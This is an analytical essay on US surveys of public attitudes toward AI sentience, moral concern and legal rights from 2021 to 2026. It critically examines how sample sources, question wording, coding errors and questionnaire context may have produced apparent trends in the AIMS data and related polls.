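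| Humans in other countries | 38.6 | 67.8 | 29 |
| Unions | 50.2 | 67.7 | 18 |
| Humans born later than that | 24.9 | 63.0 | 38 |
| Sentient AI | 23.8 | 50.0 | 26 |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | −32 |

Respondents rated only corporations as deserving less protection than sentient AI. The average rating for AI was exactly the middle of the scale, which could reflect lukewarm support, but also many people who didn't know where to put the slider.

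People wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had, which Martínez and Winter suggest may mean that people see it as more neglected than other neglected groups. But a ratio makes the gap look larger for any group that starts from a low base. In points, the gap was larger for six of the eight other groups than for AI.

Respondents also judged which groups include "at least some 'persons'" and which should have standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases. They could accept, lean towards, lean against or reject each idea, or choose an answer such as "insufficient knowledge". For sentient AI, 33.4% accepted or leaned towards personhood and 34.9% accepted or leaned towards standing, the lowest of any group on both questions. For animals, both figures were 48%.

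The personhood results are hard to interpret because 75% of respondents thought that unions include persons, but only 54% thought so of corporations. Many people were probably thinking of a union's members rather than its legal status. Martínez and Winter suspect that lawyers and the public understand the word "person" differently. In a separate survey they cite, just over 6% of US law professors counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law.

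The question about lawsuits is clearer, and its result is close to the one from Main 2021. Martínez and Winter kept undecided people in their percentages. Counting undecided people the same way in AIMS gives 31.8% support for legal rights for sentient AI. Both teams found support of about a third in the same year, though they used different questions and different sources of respondents.

### Consciousness in ChatGPT

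The studies conducted after ChatGPT's release deal mainly with whether people think AI is or could become conscious. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asking them to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 to 100. About two-thirds rated it above 1.

The two-thirds includes everyone who thought there was even a slight possibility of machine consciousness, so it doesn't show that belief in it is widespread. In Supplement 2023, only 10% said yes when asked directly whether ChatGPT is sentient. Both results could accurately describe the same public, since many people might not rule out that a chatbot has experiences even though few believe that it does.

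People who were more familiar with AI tended to attribute more consciousness to it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites this finding as an example of how readily fluent conversation suggests an inner life. If using a chatbot produces such beliefs, they should have spread along with ChatGPT. A single survey can't test that, because people already inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may use it more. A press release from the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, lists variation over time as a subject for future research.

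In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) then studied whether such beliefs affect how much people trust a language model. Like the first study, this study has no measurement from before ChatGPT for comparison.

### Subjective experience in May 2024

Noemi Dreksler and colleagues ran a more detailed survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, between 8 and 30 May 2024. They recruited 825 US adults through Prolific and, by email, 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view on the world, which includes perceiving as well as feeling. This is wider than the AIMS definition of sentience, so a robot that saw colours but never enjoyed or suffered anything would have subjective experience but would not be sentient in the AIMS sense.

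Some respondents estimated the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates.

| Date | Public, median | Public, average | AI researchers, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 5% | 16% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 36% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 58% | 70% |

The public's median for existing AI was 5%, so at least half of these respondents put the chance at 5% or more. That agrees well with Colombatto and Fleming's finding that most people see some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious.

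On average, the public also gave a 37% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Together with the 58% chance that it will by 2100, this leaves about 5% for any later date. As a group, respondents seem to expect AI to have subjective experience by 2100 or never.

In Main 2023, the average estimate of the chance of sentient AI within 100 years was 64%. The 58% estimate for sentient AI by 2100 does not show a decline, because it covered only 76 years, used a different definition, and came from a different source of respondents.

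Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI has subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The public's average answer was 62%, which suggests that most people don't require certainty. But that is far above the 16% chance they gave, on average, that existing AI has subjective experience.

When respondents imagined an AI they were confident had subjective experience, more agreed than disagreed that it should have respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. Support was weakest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as voting, and for "computing rights" such as access to energy, though 49% of the public supported computing rights. A strong majority thought such an AI should have duties, including accountability for its actions.

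Respondents supported protecting the welfare of these AI systems much less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses. Martínez and Winter found nearly the same ranking in 2021, when sentient AI scored 50, corporations 48, animals 73 and the environment 85. Both teams used Prolific, so their surveys come closest, outside AIMS, to a comparison of attitudes before and after ChatGPT's release.

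The comparison suggests that AI's rank stayed the same, which fits the AIMS finding that people rated AI well below animals and the environment in both 2021 and 2023. The two teams used different questions and scales, so the comparison is too rough to show a change of a few points in concern for AI.

### Polls from 2025 and 2026

On 30 April 2025 the polling company YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 US adults how likely it is that "some artificial intelligence (AI) systems will eventually develop consciousness". The six possible answers drew 10%, 17%, 28%, 12%, 8% and 25%. A likelihood scale with a "not sure" option normally has five answers, so the sixth may have been that AI is already conscious. If that answer came first and "not sure" came last, which is a guess from the order of the figures, 45% thought conscious AI was likely, 20% thought it unlikely and 25% didn't know.

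Pollsters asked many questions about AI in 2026, mostly about its dangers and its effects on work. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. The first 21 questions cover regulation, jobs, people's emotions about AI, and how well AI performs 22 kinds of skilled work. The closest to morality is a question about trust, on which 23% said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions. None of the 21 questions covers whether people can wrong an AI.

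Politico polled more than 2,000 adults about AI in September 2026. The political news site Talking Points Memo discussed the poll under the headline *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, but the figures in its article are all about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also reports answers on pausing AI development and on whether AI leaders warn of extinction as a marketing stunt. Neither account mentions a question about consciousness or rights, so the poll adds to the evidence on fear but not on moral concern.

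These studies cannot be combined into a trend. Martínez and Winter's baseline is about legal protection, while the later surveys focus on consciousness or subjective experience and use different definitions. Dreksler and colleagues did ask about rights, but in different words from Martínez and Winter. Pew Research Center (2025) can track worry about AI over time only because it has asked the same question since November 2021.

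Of these sources, only AIMS has data on AI consciousness and rights from both before and after ChatGPT's release. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran another AIMS wave in 2025, along with a new supplement. That wave can extend the series, but nobody can now collect a second baseline from before ChatGPT.

### One questionnaire, two sources of respondents

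Martínez and Winter recruited respondents through Prolific, as did Dreksler and colleagues, while the main AIMS waves used commercial panels. To measure how much the source of respondents affects the answers, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,510 Prolific members in November and December 2024, at the same time as the 1,099 panel members of Main 2024. Even after they weighted both samples to census figures, the answers differed significantly on 82% of the items.

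By contrast, the team's stricter analysis found significant changes between Main 2021 and Main 2023 in only about 10% of its comparisons, and the looser one found only 22 significant changes. The number of respondents was similar in the two comparisons, so greater precision can't explain the contrast. Changing the source of respondents altered far more answers than the seventeen months between the two Main surveys, which included ChatGPT's release.

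The sizes of the differences support the same conclusion. Suppose some of the people in Main 2021 answered as Prolific members did in 2024, nobody in Main 2023 did, and no one's opinion shifted between the waves. The last column of the table shows what share of Main 2021 that group would have to be to produce the whole change, calculated as the change divided by the gap.

| Measure | Change, Main 2021 to Main 2023 | Main 2024 minus Prolific | Share of Main 2021 needed |
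|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (0–100) | +3.1 | 5.0 | 62% |
| Concern for named kinds of AI (1–5) | about +0.1 | 0.43 | 23% |
| Perceived threat (1–7) | about +0.2 | 0.30 | about two-thirds |
| Support for a ban on sentient AI | +3.8 points | 9 points | 42% |
| Belief that sentient AI already exists | +0.7 points | 6 points | 12% |

These gaps cast doubt on the AIMS trend only if the panels' membership changed between waves. Among the measures that rose significantly, concern for named kinds of AI is the most vulnerable to such a change, because one affecting less than a quarter of the sample could account for its entire rise. That would be a big change in a panel, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

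If 23% of Main 2021 had resembled Prolific members, as in the same thought experiment, their disappearance would have raised mind perception by about 1.2 points, compared with the actual 3.1. It would have raised perceived threat by about 0.07, roughly a third of the estimated increase. A single shift in who joined the panels could therefore have produced the rise in moral concern, but only part of the other two rises. This assumes that Prolific-like people in 2021 would have answered as Prolific members did three years later, which nobody can check.

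### Why demographic adjustment did not close the gaps

The obvious explanation for the 2024 gaps is that Prolific attracts different kinds of people. It does:

- Prolific members placed themselves further to the left, averaging 2.83 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), against 3.14 for the panels.
- 36% had no religion, against 22%.
- 31% worked with AI, against 19%.
- Only 6% reported an income of $100,000 or more, against 47%.

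Pauketat and colleagues then estimated how much of each gap these and other measured traits could explain. They used the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, a method that works in four steps:

1. Within each sample, estimate how strongly each trait goes with the attitude, holding the other traits constant.
2. Average the two samples' estimates.
3. Multiply each average by the difference between the samples on that trait.
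4. Add up the products. The total is the gap that the measured traits predict, and whatever remains has some other source.

Prolific members averaged 1.90 on exposure to stories and news about AI, and panel members averaged 1.43, a difference of 0.47. The average score on the index of support for three bans was 0.31 points lower on Prolific, and exposure accounted for 22.4% of that gap, or about 0.07 points. This implies that each additional point of exposure went with about 0.15 points less support for the bans.

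If the measured traits explained the gaps, removing their contribution would bring the samples close together. The last column below removes it, using the percentages Pauketat and colleagues published.

| Index | Main 2024 minus Prolific, unweighted | Gap after removing the traits' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (0–100) | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Concern for named kinds of AI (1–5) | 0.43 | 0.41 |
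| Six statements on the treatment of AI (1–7) | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Nine statements on policy and activism (1–7) | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Three bans (1–7) | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Perceived threat (1–7) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The adjustment hardly affected two of the gaps and widened the other four. It widened them because Prolific has more of the people who usually give higher ratings, such as liberals. Martínez and Winter found that liberals wanted more legal protection for sentient AI than conservatives did. In the 2024 data, the political difference alone predicted a slightly higher Prolific score on the treatment of AI, but the actual score was lower, so adjusting for politics widened the gap.

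Prolific members read and watched more about AI, which predicted less perceived threat. But they also had more direct experiences with AI, such as conversations, which predicted more perceived threat. The two effects partly cancelled out.

Weighting also fails because it relies on the same measured traits. Giving more weight to the few high earners on Prolific would do little, since income explained just 3.4% of the gap in moral concern.

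The cause must lie mostly in something Pauketat and colleagues did not measure or their model did not capture, such as an interaction between traits. Prolific members may fill in questionnaires differently from panel members. They scored lower on all six indices, including both moral concern and perceived threat, which do not obviously belong together. People who are slower to agree with statements, or who avoid the top of a scale, would produce that pattern. But a general reluctance to say yes can't be the whole explanation, because more Prolific members than panel members thought sentient AI was possible.

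The comparison also doesn't show which sample better reflects public opinion. Pauketat and colleagues treat the panels as the benchmark because they match the census on more traits. But if those traits explain so little of the difference in attitudes, matching the census on them gives only limited reassurance about the panels too. Settling this would require asking the same questions of a random sample of the kind Pew uses.

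### Comparing results across sources

Comparing a Prolific study from one year with a commercial panel study from another can create a false trend or hide a real one. In 2024, Prolific members scored 0.16 standard deviations lower than commercial panel members on the statements about policy and activism. If the same gap applied in 2021, support for letting sentient AI bring lawsuits would have been about 41% on commercial panels instead of 34.9%. The close match between Martínez and Winter's result and the AIMS result on legal rights may therefore be partly coincidence.

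The same caution applies to bans. Dreksler and colleagues note that, unlike AIMS, they found no majority for banning AI with subjective experience. In their public sample, 31% agreed with an outright government ban and 41% disagreed. Support was 43% among those who took a side, a closer match to the AIMS figures, which leave out people with no opinion. The comparable AIMS figures from late 2024 are 66% on the commercial panels and 57% on Prolific.

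Recruitment can thus explain about nine points of the 23-point gap between the two surveys. The other 14 points are too many to be due to chance. Each respondent saw a random half of the governance statements, so about 300 people took a side on the ban, which gives a margin of error of about six points.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents whether AI developers should never choose to build such systems, and 41% agreed while 31% disagreed. Among those who took a side, 57% agreed, the same as the AIMS result on Prolific. Support was 14 points higher than for the government ban, even though the platform, month and definition of subjective experience were the same.

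## What differences in wording can and cannot explain

Dreksler and colleagues asked about a ban in two ways, and the answers differed by 14 points. Agreement with the AIMS statements on harm rose by at most eight points between Main 2021 and Main 2023, so a change in wording could easily have produced the whole rise.

Pauketat and colleagues reused the 2021 questionnaire for Main 2023, changing only the answer codes for forecasts. The statements on harm, the sliders for mental capacities and the 11 ratings of moral concern had the same text and scales in both waves, so new wording can't explain any increases in these measures.

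The method for ordering the questions didn't change either. According to Pauketat and colleagues, the questionnaire began with two sections, one on the moral consideration of AI and one on its place in society, which contained the threat statements. The program randomized the order of the two sections and of the items within each. In both waves, therefore, about half the respondents had read the threat statements before they judged how people should treat AI.

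Wording can distort answers in every wave without affecting the trend. The researchers suspect, for example, that the phrase "without their consent" lowers support for a statement, because people may not think consent applies to a machine. In Main 2023, 47.9% supported a ban on using sentient AI for labour without its consent, while 61.5% supported a ban on developing sentience at all. If the phrase lowered support by ten points in both waves, the change between them would be unaffected. The phrase would distort the trend only if its effect differed between the two years.

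### The forecast question with reversed codes

The exception is the question "how many years from now do you think that robots/AIs will be sentient", which had two special codes. In 2021, 0 meant "never" and −1 meant "already", but in 2023 these meanings were swapped.

The researchers made the same change to a question about when AI welfare will become an important social issue. When analysing both waves, they counted "already" as zero years and excluded "never" answers.

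Careless typing would have distorted the two waves differently. In 2021, anyone who typed 0 to mean "already" was counted as answering "never". The researchers left out the "never" answers, so this mistake removed a short forecast and raised the median. In 2023, someone who thought there was zero chance of sentient AI might have typed 0 and been counted as answering "already", which lowered the median. Both mistakes would make forecasts appear to shorten between the waves. Mistakes with −1 could have the opposite effect, but few people would type a negative number unless they had read the instructions.

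Such mistakes can move the median a lot, because people who are guessing tend to pick round numbers. Here is an example with 100 invented respondents.

| Belief | People |
|---|---|
| Already sentient | 18 |
| 1 to 4 years | 8 |
| 5 years | 13 |
| 10 years | 12 |
| 20 years or more | 24 |
| Never | 25 |

In this example, the median of the 75 forecasts is 5 years when every answer is recorded correctly. If four of the 18 people who think AI is already sentient enter 0 under the 2021 codes, their forecasts drop out and the median of the remaining 71 is 10 years, although nobody's beliefs have changed. I chose these numbers so that the median is close to the edge of a cluster of answers, and a median in the middle of a cluster would not move.

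The real 2021 median may well sit near such an edge, because the team has published two values for it. The 2023 report by Pauketat and colleagues gives a median of 10 years for 2021 and 5 years for 2023. The paper Anthis and colleagues presented at CHI in 2025 gives 5 years for 2021, so its median from before ChatGPT is the same as the 2023 report's median from afterwards. A small difference in weighting, or in which answers the researchers excluded, could move the median from one cluster to the next.

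The accounts of the change also conflict. In the 2023 report, expectations are said to have shortened by three years, a change described as non-significant, but the medians are five years apart. The three-year figure may come from a rank-based test, which estimates the typical difference between a person in one wave and a person in the other. That estimate can differ from the gap between the medians. Anthis and colleagues report a shortening with a p-value below 0.001. This is possible even with equal medians if forecasts elsewhere in the range became shorter, whether because beliefs changed or because the codes did.

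In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Pauketat and colleagues nevertheless wrote that US adults expect sentient AI "sooner, now only in five years (median)". Five years fairly describes the 2023 answers, but "sooner" is much less well supported.

The raw data are public, so anyone could estimate how common the mistakes were. Respondents also answered a yes-or-no question about whether any existing AI is sentient. A person who answered yes in 2021 and then typed 0 almost certainly meant "already", and counting these people would give a rough error rate. Comparing only the forecasts of one year or more would avoid the codes but leave out everyone who thinks sentient AI already exists.

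Without such a check, the best evidence of a change in expectations is the estimated chance that AI will be sentient within 100 years, which rose from about 60% to 64% on a question whose wording stayed the same. The rise shows that people thought sentient AI somewhat more likely, but not that they expected it within five years.

### What the word "sentient" adds

In Supplement 2023, Pauketat and colleagues reused several of the moral statements without the word "sentient". Anthis and colleagues report the results for both versions. The margins of error in the table are based on the effective sample sizes and the assumption that 17% of respondents had no opinion.

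| Statement | Sentient AIs (Main 2023) | All AIs (Supplement 2023) | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve to be treated with respect | 71.1% | 55.7% | 15.4 | ±4.4 |
| Support for granting them legal rights | 37.7% | 26.8% | 10.9 | ±4.3 |
| Support for campaigns against their exploitation | 55.8% | 53.0% | 2.8 | ±4.6 |

The gap on respect is about four times the size of the fall in agreement between Main 2021 and Main 2023. Most of the 19-point difference between the 74.9% who thought sentient AI deserved respect in 2021 and the Supplement's 55.7% comes from comparing different questions.

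More than half of the people with an opinion still agreed that AIs in general deserve respect, although only 20% of the Supplement's respondents thought any existing AI was sentient. Some may have had future machines in mind, since the definition of "robots/AIs" included them. Others may think people should respect even things without feelings, such as war memorials. Either way, much of the 71% support for respecting sentient AI doesn't seem to depend on the AI being able to suffer. Support for legal rights also fell somewhat without the word "sentient", but it was much lower to begin with.

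Responses to the statement about exploitation barely changed, and the true difference could be zero. "Exploitation" may already suggest a victim, which would make "sentient" redundant. Some respondents may also have misread the statement as opposing the use of AI to exploit people, a position they could hold without caring about machines.

These comparisons are not a randomised test. The two versions went to separate samples in separate questionnaires, and the researchers both dropped the word and deliberately moved the statements from a survey about morality to one about risk. Respondents who have just considered human extinction may be less generous to robots whether or not the statement mentions sentience, so part of the 15-point gap could come from the surrounding questions.

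The result on exploitation puts a rough limit on how much the risk questions lowered agreement. If they lowered agreement with all three statements equally, and dropping "sentient" never increased agreement, their effect was no larger than the gap on exploitation, which is 2.8 points, or about seven at the top of its margin of error. Dropping "sentient" would then explain at least eight points of the gap on respect and three or four of the gap on legal rights. The risk questions may not have affected all three statements equally, since thinking about danger might change people's views on giving AI rights more than their views on exploiting it.

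A few statements had the same text in both surveys, so they could serve as controls. One is that the welfare of robots/AIs is among the most important social issues in the world, which did not include the word "sentient" in the main survey either. Any difference in the answers to this statement must come from the surrounding questions, the sample or the date.

A proper test of wording would show each respondent one version at random within a single questionnaire. Detecting a ten-point effect 80% of the time would take about 400 opinions on each version, so one survey the size of the Supplement would be enough. Detecting a three-point effect, like the apparent one on exploitation, would take more than 4,000 on each.

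### The same ban in two surveys

Both 2023 surveys included the identical statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." In Main 2023, 61.5% agreed with it, and in the Supplement, weeks later, 69.5% did. The eight-point gap has a margin of error of about ±4.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in 10,000.

The most likely explanation is the other questions in each survey. Main 2023 placed the ban among statements about respecting and protecting sentient AI. The Supplement opened with blocks of questions in random order, including ones on the risks of AI and on safety practices. Its respondents judged whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and whether to ban AI that is smarter than humans and the data centres that could train it. Among those questions, a ban on sentient AI would look like another precaution.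 Respondents who had already endorsed some bans may also have wanted to be consistent.

A real change in opinion could explain part of the gap. But support would have had to jump eight points in a few weeks, after rising about four in the previous seventeen months, and then fall back to the 66% found in Main 2024. Recruitment is an unlikely cause because both surveys used the same commercial panels, unlike those in the Prolific comparison.

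The Supplement also repeated some questions from a YouGov poll of 3 April 2023. Pauketat and colleagues found slightly more concern about extinction and slightly more support for a pause in AI development than YouGov had. The questionnaire may have made people more cautious, but the later date or the different panel could also explain the difference.

The researchers could test the effect of question order with data from the main waves, if the program recorded which section each person saw first. A random half of the respondents answered the threat statements before the moral section, which included the ban. Pooling the three waves would give about 1,300 answers on the ban in each half, enough to detect a difference of five or six points 80% of the time. The effect might well be smaller, since three statements about harm are a much milder prompt than the Supplement's many questions about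 risk.

### How 69% became the headline figure

Besides the 71% agreement on respect and 38% support for legal rights, the summary of Anthis and colleagues' paper puts support for banning AI smarter than humans at 63%, and for banning sentient AI at 69%. The percentages come from different surveys:

- The 71% and 38% match Main 2023. The Supplement's figures, for AIs in general, were 55.7% and 26.8%.
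- The 63% must come from the Supplement, because the main questionnaire had no statement about smarter-than-human AI.
- The 69% is also the Supplement's. Main 2023 had 61.5%.

Taking both bans from the same survey is reasonable for describing opinion in mid-2023, but it misleads a reader who compares the result with the 57.7% who supported a ban on sentient AI in 2021. Support then appears to have risen 11.8 points, about three times the 3.8-point rise between the main waves, and roughly two-thirds of the 11.8 points comes from switching surveys. The larger rise would also easily pass any test of statistical significance, which would not account for the different questionnaires, while the like-for-like rise did not survive the correction for multiple comparisons.

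The Sentience Institute makes the mistake easier by using the 69% figure in a press release that compares opinion in 2023 with opinion in 2021. Pauketat and colleagues use the comparable figures in their 2026 report, 58% for 2021 and 62% for 2023.

The same risk applies to the other two proposed bans. Pauketat and colleagues report that in Main 2021, 63.4% supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 64.6% supported a ban on robot–human hybrids. The Supplement kept the wording of both statements but put them in the same new surroundings, so their increases also need to be measured from one main wave to another.

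### One-sided arguments and the habit of agreeing

The Supplement tested how much an argument inside a question affects the answer. It used two versions of a question about whether people would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The other gave only the view of the pause's critics, that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits.

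Support for a pause was 69.1% when the question included the argument for it and 65.9% when it included only the argument against it. These percentages are based on all respondents, including those with no opinion, so they aren't comparable with the AIMS agreement figures. If separate groups answered the two versions, the 3.2-point difference could be due to chance. If the same people answered both, the comparison is more precise, but some of them may have repeated their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves.

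The check suggests that support for slowing AI down doesn't depend on a sympathetic introduction. It's less informative about the agree–disagree statements that make up most of AIMS. The pause question names both options, support and oppose, so people with no view have no obvious default. A statement such as "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" offers only one position, which people may accept just to be agreeable. People had also heard arguments about a pause in the news for weeks, whereas opinions on sentient robots are probably less settled, judging by how many people had none.

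Another pair of statements in the Supplement tests the habit of agreeing more directly. One was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and the other replaced "support" with "oppose". Among people with an opinion on both, the agreement figures would add up to 100% if everyone answered consistently. If, for example, 70% agreed with the first and 45% with the second, at least 15% must have agreed with both. The moral statements have no exact opposites, although Pauketat and colleagues also asked people in 2021 whether humans "have the right to use artificial beings however they want to". Someone who agreed with both that and the statement on respect may well have been agreeing out of habit.

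If respondents' tendency to agree with any statement stays constant between waves, it does not affect the measured change, but a weakening tendency would lower agreement even with identical wording. Suppose that 20 out of 100 respondents have no settled view and agree with whatever they read, while 65% of the other 80 agree, making total agreement 72%. If five of the 20 then form a view and divide in the same proportions as the 80, total agreement falls to about 70%, though nobody who already had a considered opinion has changed it.

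A weakening habit of agreeing with survey statements could account for up to half of the 3.8-point fall in agreement that sentient AI deserves respect. It can't explain the rise in perceived threat. The threat statements are also agree–disagree items, so a weaker habit of agreeing would have lowered agreement with them too, and the real increase in worry would be slightly larger than the one AIMS recorded.

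## More attention to AI or new beliefs about it

The main AIMS waves used nearly identical questions, so most of the rises between 2021 and 2023 must come from changes in people's answers or in who joined the panels. If people's answers changed, one possible reason is that AI had become more salient, meaning more present in the news and in people's minds. Someone who has just read three articles about dangerous AI may agree more readily that AI could be harmful, even if their considered view hasn't changed. The other possible reason is that people came to believe something new about what AI is or can do.

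The two overlap, because many people get their beliefs about AI from the news, but they lead to different predictions.

| | If only attention rose | If beliefs changed | What the surveys found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AI stories and news | Higher | Higher or level | Significantly higher in 2023 than in 2021 |
| "Not sure" whether any existing AI is sentient | Fewer | Either direction | No significant change |
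| Answers that changed | Those on subjects in the news | Those on what AI is and can do | Perceived threat and analytical thinking rose most clearly |
| Situation by late 2024 | Back towards 2021 | Still changed | Mind perception fell back, but threat and concern for named kinds of AI stayed higher |

Neither explanation fits all the findings. The third row doesn't help distinguish them, because the danger and cleverness of AI were prominent in the news in early 2023, and people can also believe that AI is dangerous or clever.

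### Exposure to stories and news

AIMS has two questions about contact with AI. Respondents report how often they interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them and choose their own behaviour, and how often they read or watch AI-related material, from films and comics to news and journal papers. In their report on Main 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found significantly more exposure to AI narratives than in 2021. They suggest that the rise in perceived threat may result partly from media coverage of the risks.

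Self-reported exposure is an imperfect measure of what people saw. Once AI is a popular subject, people may notice and remember material they would have overlooked two years earlier, or label more of it "AI". But either would be a sign that AI had become more salient.

Exposure was also related to moral views before ChatGPT. In Main 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure predicted five of the six moral indices and seven of nine forecasts about sentient AI, after controlling for other traits. Owning an AI device predicted none of them. They inferred that stories and information may matter more to public opinion than the devices people own.

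That inference is weaker than it looks. Their exposure measure averages the two questions about contact, so half of it concerns interaction with AI rather than stories about it. The devices they had in mind included robotic vacuums, which give their owners little reason to think about machine minds. The result on ownership also doesn't match the team's later paper, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which lists owning AI devices and reading or watching AI content among the strongest predictors of people's attitudes.

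Even a consistent link between exposure and concern would not show what causes it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may come to like things simply because they are familiar, or that a trait such as openness to new experiences may make people more interested in science fiction and also more sympathetic to machines. If the second explanation is right, a year of heavy news coverage would increase exposure without changing anyone's concern.

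The 2024 comparison between the commercial panels and Prolific lets us estimate how much extra exposure would have been needed to produce the changes since 2021. Pauketat and colleagues published the share of each gap in attitudes between the two sources that exposure accounts for. Multiplying that share by the gap, then dividing by the 0.47-point difference in exposure, gives the difference in attitude associated with one more point of exposure.

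| Index | Difference per point of exposure | Change, Main 2021 to Main 2023 | Rise in exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (0–100) | +2.9 | +3.1 | 1.1 points |
| Concern for named kinds of AI (1–5) | +0.08 | about +0.1 | 1.2 points |
| Six statements on the treatment of AI (1–7) | +0.17 | slightly down | A fall |
| Perceived threat (1–7) | −0.21 | about +0.2 | A fall |

Rises of more than one point are implausible. Average exposure in Main 2024 was only 1.43, so it would have had to start close to zero. An increase of about 0.13 would have been enough for statistical significance between the first two waves. If exposure rose by 0.3 points, more than twice that minimum, the estimates imply an increase of about 0.9 points in mind perception and 0.02 in concern. (The needed rises are about a tenth smaller if "exposure" in this analysis means the average of both questions.)

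Increased exposure to AI doesn't by itself explain the rise in perceived threat, because people with more exposure perceived slightly less threat. People with more direct experiences with AI perceived more threat, but the entire difference in experiences between the panels and Prolific corresponds to only 0.15 points of threat. The public's experiences can't have changed that much by spring 2023, since only 29% of the panel sample had conversed with an AI by late 2024.

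The Prolific sample was more familiar with AI but showed less moral concern for it, which is further evidence against the idea that exposure to AI alone raises concern. Unmeasured differences between the two groups could still hide a real effect of exposure, so the comparison doesn't show that exposure reduces concern.

These calculations use differences between people in 2024 to estimate the effect of a change over time, so they could mislead if the content of the coverage changed. For example, an article about a friendly robot in 2021 and one about extinction in 2023 both count as exposure. Greater attention to AI could therefore still explain the rise in perceived threat if its effect depended on what the news was about as well as how much of it there was.

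### How many people had heard of AI or used it

Pew's surveys show that attention and use grew after ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the following shares of US adults.

| Date | Heard or read "a lot" about AI | Interact with AI at least several times a day | Had used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 28% | – |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | – | 18% |
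| February–March 2024 | – | 22% | 23% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 27% | – |
| February–March 2025 | – | – | 34% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 31% | – |
| February 2026 | 48% | 36% | 44% |

Pew reworded the first and last questions in 2026, so the final change in those columns is less certain. The series also has no data from before ChatGPT's release. Its first survey began on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks later, and by then 85% of adults had heard at least a little about AI.

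In July 2023, after Main 2023 had finished, about 73% of adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 18% had tried it. If use alone had caused the rise in mind perception, the average user would have had to raise their rating by about 17 points out of 100, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. For use alone to raise agreement that AI may harm "me personally" by eight percentage points, about nine in ten of the users who did not already agree would have had to change their answer. Effects that large are unlikely, so if ChatGPT caused these changes, it probably did so mainly through what people heard about it.

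How much people had heard about AI doesn't track their worry well either. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share who had heard a lot rose by seven points, and the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 14. Over the next two years, the share who had heard a lot rose by another 14 points, while the share who were more concerned slipped from 52% to 50%. If more awareness steadily produced more worry, concern would have kept rising. A sharp change in what people heard in early 2023 and a limit on how many people worry easily both fit the timing better.

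The same mismatch affects mind perception, which fell back to its 2021 level by late 2024 although more people had heard a lot about AI. Attention could still have surged temporarily, because people were asked how much they had heard, and someone who heard a lot in 2023 can truthfully say so in 2024 even if they have stopped following the subject. Answers to the AIMS question about how often people read or watch AI material could fall as interest fades, so their averages across the three waves would be a better test of whether attention had settled.

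Young adults' awareness of AI grew fastest. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues 2025), the share of adults under 30 who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2022 to 62% in 2025, while the share among people aged 65 and over rose 13 points to 32%. Young people are also more likely to believe that AI is already sentient. In Main 2023, 25.6% of respondents aged 18 to 35 thought that some existing AI was sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 and over. If hearing about AI led people to this belief, it should have become more common among the young as their awareness grew, which could be tested by comparing age groups across the AIMS waves. The share of all respondents who held it hardly changed, so any increase among the young must have been small or offset by a decline among older people.

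Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people but are also more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on their own lives.

By late 2024, 29% of AIMS panel members had conversed with an AI. That is close to the 33% of Pew's respondents that August who had used a chatbot, and far below Prolific's 64%. The panels therefore seem a better guide than Prolific to how much contact people had with AI, but not necessarily to the public's moral views.

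Pollsters' estimates of AI use can differ greatly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of 1,505 adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Three months earlier, Pew found that 49% ever used a chatbot. Part of the gap may come from what people count as use, since 60% of Pew's respondents read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Both organisations found that use is increasing, but only comparisons within one series can show by how much.

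### Undecided answers

The share of people who were not sure whether any existing AI is sentient barely changed despite months of discussion about chatbots, from 39.0% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. Answers to the question also did not change significantly between 2021 and 2023. If AI became harder to ignore, fewer people should have been unsure.

Answers about whether AI could *ever* be sentient fit the prediction slightly better. The share of respondents who were not sure fell from 42% in 2021 to 38% in 2023, then rose to 40% in 2024. Over the same years, the share answering "yes" rose from 35% to 38%, then returned to 35%. A burst of attention that faded would produce this pattern, but the fall in "not sure" answers is within the margin of error of about 4.3 points.

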